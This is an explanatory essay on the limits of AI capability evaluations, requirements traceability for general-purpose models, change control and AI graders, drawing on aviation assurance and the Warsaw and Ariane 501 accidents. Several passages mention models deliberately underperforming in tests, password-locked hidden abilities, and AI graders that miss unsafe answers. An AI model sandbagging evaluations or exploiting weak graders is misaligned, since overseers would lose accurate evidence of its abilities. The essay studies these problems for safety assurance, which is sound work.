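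Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on what a model can do. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws it was given. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better method, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

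A million runs of the original test would have measured the 5% very precisely without revealing the 71%. The 3/*n* limit likewise fails when an attacker chooses the inputs, because it covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Levy and Perl's statistical certificate for neural networks uses random changes to the inputs and excludes malicious attacks by design.

Repeated attempts are a smaller problem, and testers can account for them with arithmetic. If an attacker can make 100 attempts, a 0.05% chance of success on each gives almost a 5% chance overall. To show with 95% confidence that the chance per attempt is no higher than 0.05%, testers need 3/0.0005, or 6,000, runs without a success. But this bound applies only to the attack method they tested.

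Barnett and Thiergart do allow a weaker claim about misuse. If testers are better than any likely attacker at eliciting the model's abilities, their failure is evidence that the attacker would fail too. Testers can have real advantages, such as a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. The developer must then protect the weights, because a thief would gain the same advantages. For harm caused by the model itself, outperforming human attackers at elicitation is not enough, since the model may use abilities that nobody managed to elicit or may deliberately underperform in tests.

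### How much better elicitation can reveal

More recent studies suggest that fine-tuning is the most reliable way to elicit a hidden ability. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Good prompts were enough for multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the most thoroughly hidden ability.

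OpenAI used fine-tuning this way before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cyberattacks. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. This result is much better evidence of inability than a low score from an ordinary chat session, but its strength depends on how well OpenAI trained the model.

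Fine-tuning also needs examples. Testers can train a model on known kinds of software flaw, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no examples of undiscovered kinds.

A larger computing budget can raise scores even without new methods. In 2026 AISI researchers reported that models did up to 59% better on simulated network attacks when given ten times as many tokens, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

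Developers can allow for such gains with a safety margin, by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a 40% success rate would be dangerous and the developer acts at 20%. This margin covers a doubling of the score, which would have been enough for the 59% gain but not for GPT-4 Turbo's fourteenfold rise. A factor of two is reasonable for an attacker who only spends more, but it is hard to say what factor would cover one with better tools.

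### A claim with an expiry date

A defensible inability claim names the methods that testers tried and the date on which it lapses. The strongest models have already broken into a hardened simulated network, so this invented example concerns a small model:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | One version of a customer-service model, whose weights only the developer holds |
| Task | Take over a simulated office network without human help |
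| Attacker | One person with public hacking tools and enough money for 100 attempts |
| Methods tried | Public tools, tools built for this test, and fine-tuning on 500 solved exercises |
| Result | No success in 6,000 runs with each method |
| Margin | The best run completed 3 of the 20 steps |
| Expiry | Three months, or sooner if someone steals the weights or releases much better tools |

The result gives a statistical limit only for the three methods tested. For untested methods, the developer has to rely on the margin. A new tool would have to carry the model through 17 more steps, which seems unlikely within three months. But if the model fails most of those steps for the same reason, such as losing track of long outputs, one improvement could be enough. The developer should therefore read the failed runs and record why they failed.

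The expiry date is useful only if the developer can respond by testing again or withdrawing the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy, so the claim for an open-weight model like gpt-oss would have to cover tools that don't exist yet.

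## Why general-purpose models have no complete list of requirements

An inability claim covers one task. To argue that a whole model is safe enough, a developer would need evidence about every task that matters, and so would have to list those tasks. Aircraft engineers have such a list in their requirements. A four-step argument suggests that developers of general-purpose models cannot have one:

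1. Trace links can be complete only relative to a finite list.
2. Engineers derive that list from the system's intended function, meaning what it is for.
3. A general-purpose model has no bounded intended function.
4. "Complete tracing" therefore has no definite meaning for such a model.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes a set of requirements under DO-178C as complete when every later item traces back to an earlier intention and later evidence supports every intention. A reviewer can check this for 40 requirements or 4,000 but, almost by definition, needs a list of them to do so. A full traceability matrix can still omit something important, as the anti-theft device's matrix omitted ferries.

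Engineers can use the intended function to look for such omissions. Ground spoilers have one function, so engineers can ask what would happen if the panels rose too early, too late, on one side only or not at all. They may still miss something, but anyone who later thinks of a new danger can tell whether it belongs on the spoilers' list.

A team with a long list of requirements can still measure its progress. If it has tested 4,900 of 5,000 requirements, it is 98% finished. A developer that has run 5,000 evaluation tasks on a general-purpose model can't calculate how much of the testing is done, because it has no total number of requirements to divide by.

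Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Using machine learning isn't enough to make that step true, because a learned system can have a single fixed task.

### Machine learning with one fixed task

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyzes an aircraft system that uses a neural network to spot "no entry" signs at airports and warn pilots who are about to taxi past one. Nobody can trace the network's individual weights to a requirement, but engineers know what the network is for, so they can work out how well it has to perform.

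If the crew loses the warning without noticing, that counts as a Minor failure, because the pilots should see the sign themselves. The limit is one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. The safety assessment therefore allows missed signs to cause a failure on four flights in 10,000. Pai halves that to two in 10,000, assuming a flight passes two signs on average. The network examines 12 images during each approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in enough of them.

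Suppose the rule requires the network to detect the sign in at least six of 12 images, and its misses are independent. A network that misses the sign in 12% of images would miss it in seven or more of the 12 about 1.6 times in 10,000, which meets the target. The requirement "Miss the sign in no more than 12% of images" can be checked, and it traces back to a limit for the whole aircraft.

The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent from one image to the next, since fog or a dirty lens could hide the sign in all 12. If that happened on one approach in 1,000, the system would miss at least ten signs in 10,000, five times the target, however well the network did in clear weather.

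EASA generalises this approach in its concept paper on machine learning by turning the V-model into a W. The outer strokes still run from requirements to their verification, while the middle covers data, training and checks on the trained model. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) calls the older requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. EASA still expects "a complete set of requirements" for the learned component, and mainly changes the evidence that supports them.

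Data takes over much of the role of code. For the sign detector, the applicant would record where each image came from, how people labelled it and how it was processed before training. The applicant would also keep the test images separate from the training images.

Another change is the emphasis on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component must work. Applicants list these conditions, such as brightness and blur from a vibrating camera, and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system. Experts then review whether the conditions and their ranges are complete. If the domain includes snow but none of the images show it, the applicant has found a forward gap.

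Finally, the applicant uses statistics to show that the component is right often enough, as with the 12% limit. Derived requirements are treated almost the same as before. For example, if someone decides during training to discard blurred images, and no higher requirement calls for that, the safety assessors need to know.

### The state of the standards

Much of this guidance is still in draft. A paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of aviation directors gives the dates of the agency's own documents, and the web page of EUROCAE's working group *WG-114* gives the latest target date for ED-324. The American standards body SAE International is developing the same text under the name ARP6983.

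| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Published as guidance in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Adds more AI techniques and advanced automation | Released on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed on 10 November 2025 |
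| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Development and assurance of aviation systems that use machine learning | Draft; publication due on 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |

EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The techniques in the proposed Issue 3 include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. According to EASA (2026), Issue 3 also explores operations with no person present.

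The first issue of ED-324 will be much narrower. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides based on a draft. Applicants can use it only up to Level C, so the Level A spoiler software would be out of scope. The committee set these limits as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology.

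ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model broadly, as a construct that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A language model would fit that definition, but the standard takes the vehicle's requirements as given. Nolte and colleagues point out that it also calls for traceability from the whole vehicle down to the AI component without giving a specific method.

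All these documents assume that someone can state the component's task in advance. In September 2026, EASA still listed large language models among "emerging technologies" for discussion.

### What fails when the task is open

The evidence that works for a sign detector depends on its fixed task:

| Evidence | Sign detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Taxiing aircraft, with set ranges for light, weather and blur | Anything a user can type, upload or connect to the model |
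| Representative test data | Images sampled across those ranges | Developers can sample past use, but not a settled range of future uses |
| A correct answer | The sign is there or it isn't | Often a matter of judgement, as with a summary of a legal dispute |
| Error rate | Missed signs divided by signs passed | Measurable for one chosen task at a time |
| Data records | Origin and label of every image | Possible to keep, but a poor guide to the abilities that training will produce |

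Relins and Birks (2026) make a similar argument about police work in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Developers of a face-matching system decide what counts as a correct answer when they define the task. But a general-purpose model's summary of a witness statement might contain only true sentences and still mislead a detective by leaving something out.

Relins and Birks conclude that accuracy "cannot be quantified over unbounded outputs". That is true of the model as a whole, but a police force could have officers check 500 summaries of witness statements for missing facts and calculate an error rate. That rate would give little information about the model's accuracy on any other task an officer gave it.

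Safety cases have the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues write that a traditional safety case depends on the system behaving as specified and on engineers having analysed all the hazards. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on neither, so they often have to argue by comparison. For example, they may argue that a model is no riskier than the system it replaces, which may never have been certified either. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have always dealt with uncertainty, but they think it arises in different places and at different times with these models, since a new prompt or tool can change the risk after the assessment.

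Cars also meet situations nobody foresaw. Nolte and colleagues argue that this open environment, and not only machine learning, breaks the established approach to verification and validation. But a car's function stays the same. Its designers may never have thought of a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, but they know the car should not hit one. The user of a general-purpose model supplies both the situation and the function. Defining the model's function as "do what the user asks" would put the hazards of every possible request on the list.

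Household robots that follow spoken instructions combine both problems. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that automotive-style hazard analysis starts from a finite list of functions, which such a robot doesn't have. The researchers' software breaks an instruction into risk factors and uses a language model to identify how they could interact. For a robot carrying hot soup near a child, it found that an emergency stop to avoid hitting the child could spill the soup on them. The researchers expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazards. This could save analysts a lot of work, but the results depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, and adding another could reveal more hazards.

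### Unknown harms, capabilities and uses

A developer's list can be incomplete in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

An unknown harm is a kind of damage that nobody has considered. For example, a developer may have studied what happens when one company gets bad advice from a model, but not when 10,000 companies get the same advice on the same morning.

An unknown capability is something the model can do that nobody has tested. Suppose a model can use the plants and kerbstones in the background of a photograph to work out where it was taken. Stalking is already on the developer's list of harms, but nobody has connected it to a model that describes pictures.

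An unknown use is a task the developer did not expect people to give the model. For example, nurses might ask a model to summarise medication charts when the developer tested it on business reports. Both the model's ability to summarise and the harm from a wrong dose are familiar, but nobody has tested whether the model gets doses right when it summarises a chart.

Harms, capabilities and uses each need a different kind of search. Specialists and people who might be affected can suggest harms. Testers can look for capabilities in the finished model, as in automated capability discovery. Developers have to study what customers do to learn about uses, which is difficult once people can download the weights.

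Brake engineers know the main harms and choose what the brakes can do, so what they don't know is mostly about driving situations, including the unknown unsafe scenarios covered by ISO 21448. The developer of a general-purpose model has to search for harms, capabilities and uses at the same time. Ten harms, 50 capabilities and 200 uses make 100,000 combinations. Most would be meaningless, but each newly discovered capability would add another 2,000 to consider.

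### Behaviour specifications as requirements

Developers do write requirements for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how its models should behave. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the companies that build on its models, and those above instructions from users. It includes examples of good and bad answers. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude and lists seven "hard constraints" that Claude should never violate.

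These documents allow more tracing than one might expect from the four-step argument. For example, OpenAI forbids its models to help create biological weapons. Testers can link that rule to a set of prompts and each prompt back to the rule. A rule without prompts is a forward gap. This works even if the model's weights can't be traced, as it did for the sign detector.

But some of the rules are too general for a pass-or-fail test. Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. Even the hard constraints are meant for flagrant cases, in which the model knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it is doing something forbidden, so a tester who sees a harmful answer would also need to know what the model understood about the request.

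A more basic difference appears when testers trace backwards from functions to requirements. Aircraft requirements describe everything the software should do, so any function without a requirement is suspect. A behaviour specification mostly lets the model help with whatever the rules don't restrict. Neither writing a sonnet nor using kerbstones to work out where a photograph was taken has or needs its own entry, so comparing the model's abilities with the specification would not identify the second as an orphan.

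Behaviour specifications are therefore most useful for claims about what a model will not do, rather than what it cannot do.

### Products with a narrow purpose

Companies can also answer that customers use products, and a product can have a bounded function even if the model inside it doesn't. Aviation regulators approve equipment for a stated purpose. In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests asking applicants what task a system supports, where its operating domain ends and what people should not use it for. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, similarly argue that a general AI standard can specify methods and records but cannot set one error limit for every industry. A provider would declare its product's purpose and foreseeable misuse, then trace hazards to controls and tests. Standards for medicine or transport would supply the error limits.

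This works well if something outside the model enforces the boundary. Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to answer customers. If the model can only choose one of 30 prewritten replies, the bank can check all 30 and trace each one to a purpose. The model may be able to give detailed answers about chemistry, but customers can't get them. A wrong reply can still do harm, but the bank can measure how often that happens.

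If the model writes its own replies, the bank's list covers only the questions customers are supposed to ask, and they can ask others. Relins and Birks warn that tailored packaging can make such a product look purpose-built even though it keeps the general model's traits. A filter for off-topic requests would help, but the bank would then need evidence that customers can't get around it. If the model can also run commands, its permissions matter more than its instructions, because giving it an account that can't transfer money is much firmer protection than telling it not to.

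A company can trace the requirements for a particular product, but this is least useful to the company that trained the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to general-purpose models for purposes their customers choose, so they still have to decide whether the underlying model is safe enough to offer to customers with other uses.

### A finite list of harms

A model with unlimited uses doesn't necessarily pose unlimited kinds of harm. A car can hit a pedestrian or cyclist in countless ways, but the requirement to "prevent collisions with vulnerable road users" covers them all. AI developers could likewise start with a few outcomes they want to prevent, such as mass deaths, and work backwards from those. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has only four thresholds.

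This is a good reply to the claim that no useful list is possible. A developer can even make its list logically complete by adding a row for everything else:

| Harm | Scenarios | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone kill many people with a known type of weapon | Written with specialists | Tests of the steps most likely to stop an attacker |
| A model contributes to many deaths in any other way | A few guesses | No set that anyone could call representative |

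The second row makes the list of harms complete, but the developer can't link that row to adequate tests. The novel cyberattacks in Goemans and colleagues' safety case are an example.

A short list of harms may be more useful for safeguards than for capability tests. A filter that recognises instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen can work whether the user claims to be a student or a novelist, so nobody has to list every use. The filter is less likely to work if the user splits the request into 20 harmless-looking questions.

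Developers should keep the second row in the matrix and say what they are doing about it. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require a public statement of which functions an evaluation covers and which interactions nobody has tested yet, with a schedule for extending the evaluation. Developers can write such a statement without counting every possible use.

### Tracing the governing documents

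Zietsman accepts that engineers can't trace a general-purpose model to requirements the way they trace ordinary code, and proposes tracing the documents that govern it instead. These include system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before users' messages arrive. The documents are written by people, have a definite length, and don't change from one answer to the next. Reviewers can link each instruction to a check and each check back to an instruction.

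Aircraft requirements are also mostly written in ordinary language, so the proposal fits DO-178C better than it might seem. Zietsman adds that vague instructions can do more damage when given to an AI model. A programmer turning "handle refunds appropriately" into code may discover that nobody has decided what "appropriately" means. A model will usually produce an answer anyway, so no later step forces anyone to notice the problem.

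Zietsman had five AI raters score 34 governing documents on seven properties, such as whether the document defines success and how people should check the output. Each property was worth up to one point, and 32 of the documents scored below 3.5 out of 7. The documents averaged 0.44 for defining success, and all of them scored zero for saying when they would need review.

The last result is striking but provides little evidence about safety, because nobody has yet shown that documents with higher scores lead to fewer failures. Zietsman also designed the scoring system and acknowledges that using it to find a gap is partly circular. With five properties instead of seven, only 37% of the documents fell below the halfway mark, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on which properties the scale includes.

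Tracing a document also can't reveal what its authors never considered. The bank's system prompt might contain 12 instructions, each with a test, and nothing about writing fake messages from the bank. The model could then write one for a customer without breaking any of the 12 instructions. Zietsman concedes that a complete document can't control what a model does and that authors can't specify dangers they don't know about. Zietsman proposes that each document state what should trigger a review, so that somebody adds the missing instruction once the danger is known.

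## Keeping links valid when the model, the tools or the threat changes

Engineers who build aircraft software already review their evidence whenever something it depends on changes. They can do this because each trace link connects named versions. Suppose the ground-spoiler test TC1 passed on version 4.1 of the software. If a programmer then edits the code, creating version 4.2, the result still holds for 4.1, but nobody knows yet whether 4.2 would pass.

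Configuration control means giving every item a version, recording which versions belong together, and allowing no unrecorded changes. When an item changes, requirements software typically marks all its links as suspect until someone reviews them. If the change only corrected a spelling mistake, the reviewer might clear a link in a minute. If the review leads to a change in a test, that test's links become suspect too, so the work spreads only as far as reviewers find real effects.

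### A change impact analysis, step by step

Suppose pilots report that the spoilers rise late after gentle landings, and a designer shortens the wheel-sensor filter from ten matching readings to four. The aircraft would then travel 14 metres after touchdown, instead of 35, before the software detects that the wheels are turning. This reverses the filter's original trade-off, making H2 (spoilers down while stopping) less likely and H1 (spoilers up in flight) more likely.

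The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), also titled *Software Approval Guidelines*, describes how to analyse such a change. The FAA replaced this version in 2018, but the FAA circular now in force still requires the analysis, in less detail. For the filter, the steps would be:

1. Record the released version, the pilots' problem report and the proposed change.
2. Follow the trace links from LLR3, the filter requirement, to its code, its tests and the recorded reason for having a filter. Tests that expect a half-second delay need new expected results.
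3. Look for effects that the links don't show, such as changes in timing, memory use or the flow of data. For example, the automatic brakes might read the same filtered signal and would now receive it 0.3 seconds sooner.
4. Ask whether the change could make flight less safe. The order specifically mentions filters and reduced safety margins, so the safety assessors would have to weigh H1 against H2.
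5. Classify the change as major or minor, and get the FAA or its delegate to agree. Equipment with a change that only the manufacturer considers minor should not go on an aircraft that flies.
6. Choose the tests to repeat, run them and record the results.

The number of changed lines does not determine whether a change is minor. The order's examples of possible minor changes include a new gain setting within a range the company has already tested. Similarly, shortening the filter might be minor if the original tests covered every length from three to twelve readings.

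For major changes to older software that moves to a different aircraft, the order describes how much to verify again:

| Part of the program | Example | What the applicant repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Wheel filter | All the verification that its software level requires |
| Affected but unchanged | Automatic brakes | Tests of the affected functions and of the part's connections to other parts, but perhaps not structural coverage inside it |
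| Unaffected | Maintenance log | Usually nothing, because the earlier approval still applies |

Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes similar categories for whole aircraft systems, with a fourth for new elements. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) includes new versions of the engineers' own tools among the changes to analyse.

Software can need new evidence even if nobody has edited it. The FAA gives the example of an air data computer from small piston aircraft that fly below 14,500 feet. If a company installs it on a corporate jet that flies at 50,000 feet, the old approval no longer covers its use.

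### Tools that check other software

Engineers often use a program to run their tests and record whether each one passed. If that program recorded a pass every time, the trace matrix would look perfect. The 2003 order therefore asks three questions about any tool:

- Could it introduce an error into the flight software, or fail to detect one?
- Will its output go unchecked by any other verification activity?
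- Does it replace, reduce or automate work that the standard requires?

If all three answers are yes, the applicant must qualify the tool by showing that it is fit for that job. If engineers independently confirm every result, the tool needs no qualification.

DO-330, published alongside DO-178C, contains the current rules for qualifying tools and sets five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5 (Pothon 2013, *DO-330/ED-215*). A tool that generates Level A flight code needs TQL-1, which takes about as much effort as the flight software itself. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them usually needs TQL-5. For software at Levels A and B, this rises to TQL-4 if the applicant also uses the tool's results to justify skipping a different check.

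Even at TQL-5, users must state what they need the tool to do and test it in the setting where they will use it. A later project can reuse the qualification if the tool, its setting and its job are the same and the project needs no stricter level. If only the setting changes, such as the workstation, users must show that the earlier tests still represent the new setting. If the tool itself changes, users identify what to verify again through an impact analysis. Zietsman emphasises that the applicant bears the burden of proof, so the qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that it still applies.

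### What makes an AI result suspect

In the earlier small-firm example, the 20% success rate in the simulated office belongs to one set of weights, tools, tasks and test conditions. The developer should record the version of each, along with the attacker it had in mind. Several kinds of change would then make links suspect:

| Change | What becomes suspect | A sensible first check |
|---|---|---|
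| New weights | Every result from the old weights | Run quick automated tests on both versions |
| Better agent software or tools | Low scores and inability claims | Retry the failed tasks with the new tools |
| A larger test-time budget (more computing per attempt) | Low scores and inability claims | Raise the budget on a sample of tasks and see whether scores climb |
| A changed grader | Every score the old grader gave, if the developer wants to compare it with new ones | Regrade the stored answers |
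| A leaked test set | High scores, because the model may have memorised answers | Write new questions of the same kind and compare |
| A new kind of attacker | The choice of bottleneck, threshold and test participants | Ask the specialists whether the old bottleneck still stops this attacker |

Noting whether a result could overstate or understate a model's ability saves work. Better tools give no reason to doubt that a model can do something it has already done. A low score on a leaked test is still fairly good evidence of inability, unless the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

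A new attacker is easy to overlook because the product has not changed. Aviation has also had trouble fitting attackers into its procedures. AIA (2022), a report from the US aerospace industry's trade association, found that guidance on cybersecurity impact analysis did not match established processes for systems, software and hardware.

Companies that build on someone else's model have less control over which version they use. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without telling its customers, so a customer can't assume that the system it assessed will stay the same. A bank in this position could ask for a fixed version, or run a small set of tests every day to detect a change.

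### AI graders as unqualified tools

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. If nobody checks the grades, the answer to each of the FAA's three questions is close to yes. Such a grader can miss a dangerous answer, no other activity confirms its grades, and it replaces an expert's work. In aviation terms, an unchecked grader is a verification tool that needs qualification.

The FAA was lenient with verification tools because an error reaches the aircraft only if one process introduces it and another fails to detect it. That reasoning is weaker for dangerous capabilities because a model can acquire one without anyone making a mistake, so a single failure by the grader may be enough to hide it.

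The 2003 order also allows only deterministic tools to qualify. The FAA interpreted this generously for verification tools, allowing the output to vary as long as every variation is correct. An AI grader could therefore word its explanations differently each time, but not mark the same answer right on one run and wrong on another, because one of those verdicts would be an error.

Graders can be accurate when they have a reference answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to compare models' answers with summaries of the expected unsafe answer. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, and one agreed with 96% of them and the other with 95%. However, the grader returned an empty label for 5% of the 6,920 answers, and the researchers counted these as "false". In a capability test, counting empty labels this way could lower a model's score by up to five percentage points.

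The overall error rate can also hide a bias in one direction. The AI grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) agreed with people on 88.3% of legal answers, but nearly all the disagreements were correct answers that it marked wrong. People judged 72.0% of the answers correct, and the grader only 62.1%. If these were scores on a dangerous-capability test with a cut-off of 70%, the model would have crossed it when graded by people but not when graded by the AI.

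*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar bias in GPT-4o-mini, an older model used to judge whether responses were safe. It agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, but 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses that it called safe. It had labelled 100 of the 200 safe, so 13% of those labels were wrong. If the model called 50 of 1,000 responses unsafe and that rate held for the rest, about 173 of the 1,000 would really be unsafe.

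A grader may also work for one kind of answer and fail for another. In *BenGER* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could replace an expert when grading human-written answers to German legal problems, but failed on AI-written answers. Under DO-330, moving from human-written to AI-written answers would count as a change of setting. A developer that releases a new model may therefore have to recheck its old grader, because the new model's answers may differ in style.

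Replacing the grader changes some results too. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 disagreed on 3.4% of verdicts in one part of *Risky-Bench* (2026), and on 6.0% where the attack came through the user's instructions. These small differences could matter for a score close to a threshold.

Experts also disagree, which limits how well any grader can do. In *PRBench* (2025), the best graders agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (roughly 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The research organisation RAND found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points among its graders, though the best one matched a small group of non-experts. Graders do much worse when someone is attacking the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found them only slightly better than chance at judging such tests.

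Developers could borrow a simple form of qualification by stating what share of dangerous answers the grader may miss, then having experts mark a sample of the current model's answers. To show with 95% confidence that the grader misses at most 5%, they would need it to catch every one of about 60 answers that experts consider dangerous. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical method that estimates a grader's biases while answering the main evaluation question, which would make regular checks easier.

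### When developers say they will test again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a group that evaluates AI models, collects the rules that companies had published by December 2025:

| Company | When it assesses a model again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | After a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) since the last full assessment, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
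| OpenAI | For new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and major changes in how a model is available, such as releasing its weights |
| Google DeepMind | When a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |
| Microsoft | At least every six months for a first screening, with deeper tests if the model shows frontier capabilities |
| Amazon | Before major updates that could meaningfully improve capabilities |
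| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |

Anthropic has since revised its policy, which now promises a Risk Report every three to six months.

These rules mostly cover new weights, better performance and the passage of time. None of the passages on timing that METR quotes mentions a changed grader, a leaked test set or a new kind of attacker, although companies may deal with these internally. The EU's Code of Practice has a broader rule, which requires signatories to update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that the justification for accepting its risks "has been materially undermined". Any change in the earlier table could undermine a justification, but the company has to notice which justification depends on which result, and trace links would help it do so.

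A company that releases a model every three weeks would release eight or nine in the six months between assessments. If each is 10% better than the last, performance more than doubles after eight releases, even though no single release looks important. Anthropic's rule avoided this problem by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment. Better tools can also raise a model's score sharply within those six months, so OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

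### Whether the pace makes this impossible

Repeating everything this often may be impractical. The simulated office exercise takes several weeks, so a developer with a three-week release cycle might not finish testing one model before releasing the next.

Aircraft engineers use impact analysis to avoid repeating everything after a change. The case for doing the same in AI assessment is convincing for changes outside the model's weights. If the developer replaces the grader, it can regrade stored answers without recruiting anyone. If specialists identify a new attacker, they can follow the links from the affected scenario and leave the other scenarios alone.

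That argument is much less convincing for new weights. An engineer can show that the maintenance log never reads the wheel filter, but further training can change billions of weights at once, and nobody can yet trace those changes well enough to show that a model's cyber abilities are unaffected. The developer therefore has to measure the effect, usually with quick tests first and expensive ones only if the quick tests reveal a meaningful change. This works only if the quick tests predict the results of the expensive ones, which nobody has yet checked for the security puzzles and the office exercise.

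A developer can also save work by assuming that a new model has every dangerous capability its predecessor had. The developer can then keep the same safeguards and skip tests that could only confirm the need for them. It would still have to test the safeguards, because the new model might refuse requests less often, and check whether the model had reached the next capability threshold.

Developers could also agree before each release on what would require a new assessment. According to Zietsman, the FDA's change control plans for medical AI require manufacturers to specify in advance which changes may be made to an algorithm and what performance would trigger a new submission. An AI developer could similarly publish the quick-test score that would require it to run the full assessment. Otherwise, the people who decide whether an update is minor may already know that calling it major would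 delay the release.

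## Accidents in which requirements were met but hazard assumptions were wrong

Change control keeps evidence up to date, but it doesn't help much if an assumption was wrong from the start. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended. In the first four accidents below, the software largely did what its designers had specified. The fifth, the loss of Mars Polar Lander, illustrates the kind of mistake that tracing is good at catching.

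### Warsaw, 1993

The ground-spoiler rule in the earlier example is a simplified version of the one on the Airbus A320. The A320's armed spoilers rose only if both main struts were compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots. Compressing a strut took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. Reverse thrust, which uses the engines to slow the aircraft, worked only with both struts compressed. The pilots could not override these rules.

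The rules guard against spoilers or reverse thrust in flight. They depend on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway will almost immediately compress both struts or spin up its wheels.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left strut did not compress until nine seconds and 755 metres later. At that speed the wings still supported much of the aircraft's weight, and the tyres were probably sliding on water from touchdown.

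The spoilers and reverse thrust then came on as designed, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

The investigators calculated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. It had covered more than twice that distance while the left strut was still extended, so earlier braking might have prevented the crash. But the investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the tailwind was well above the aircraft's limit and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. They listed the braking logic as a factor that also affected the crew's options.

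A perfect trace matrix would have linked the spoiler rule to its code and to a full set of passed tests. One of those tests would have checked that the spoilers stayed down when one strut was extended and the wheels were turning slowly. The accident aircraft would have passed that test, because its spoilers stayed down under those conditions at Warsaw.

### Ariane 501, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 with almost the same software. The unit's specification required it to shut down its processor after any software exception (an error that interrupts normal execution). The designers chose this response because they assumed that exceptions come from random hardware faults, in which case an identical backup unit would probably still be working.

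Engineers had also assumed that a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's sideways speed, would stay small. The software converted this value to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three, including horizontal bias, were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

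That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, the value became too large and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down 0.05 seconds later because it ran the same software. The rocket's main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles, and the rocket broke up.

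The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification. Even a complete traceability matrix would therefore not have shown that a test was missing, because it would have contained no requirement for the unit to work on that trajectory. The inquiry board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem. Its chairman nevertheless praised the programme for the "completeness and traceability of documents".

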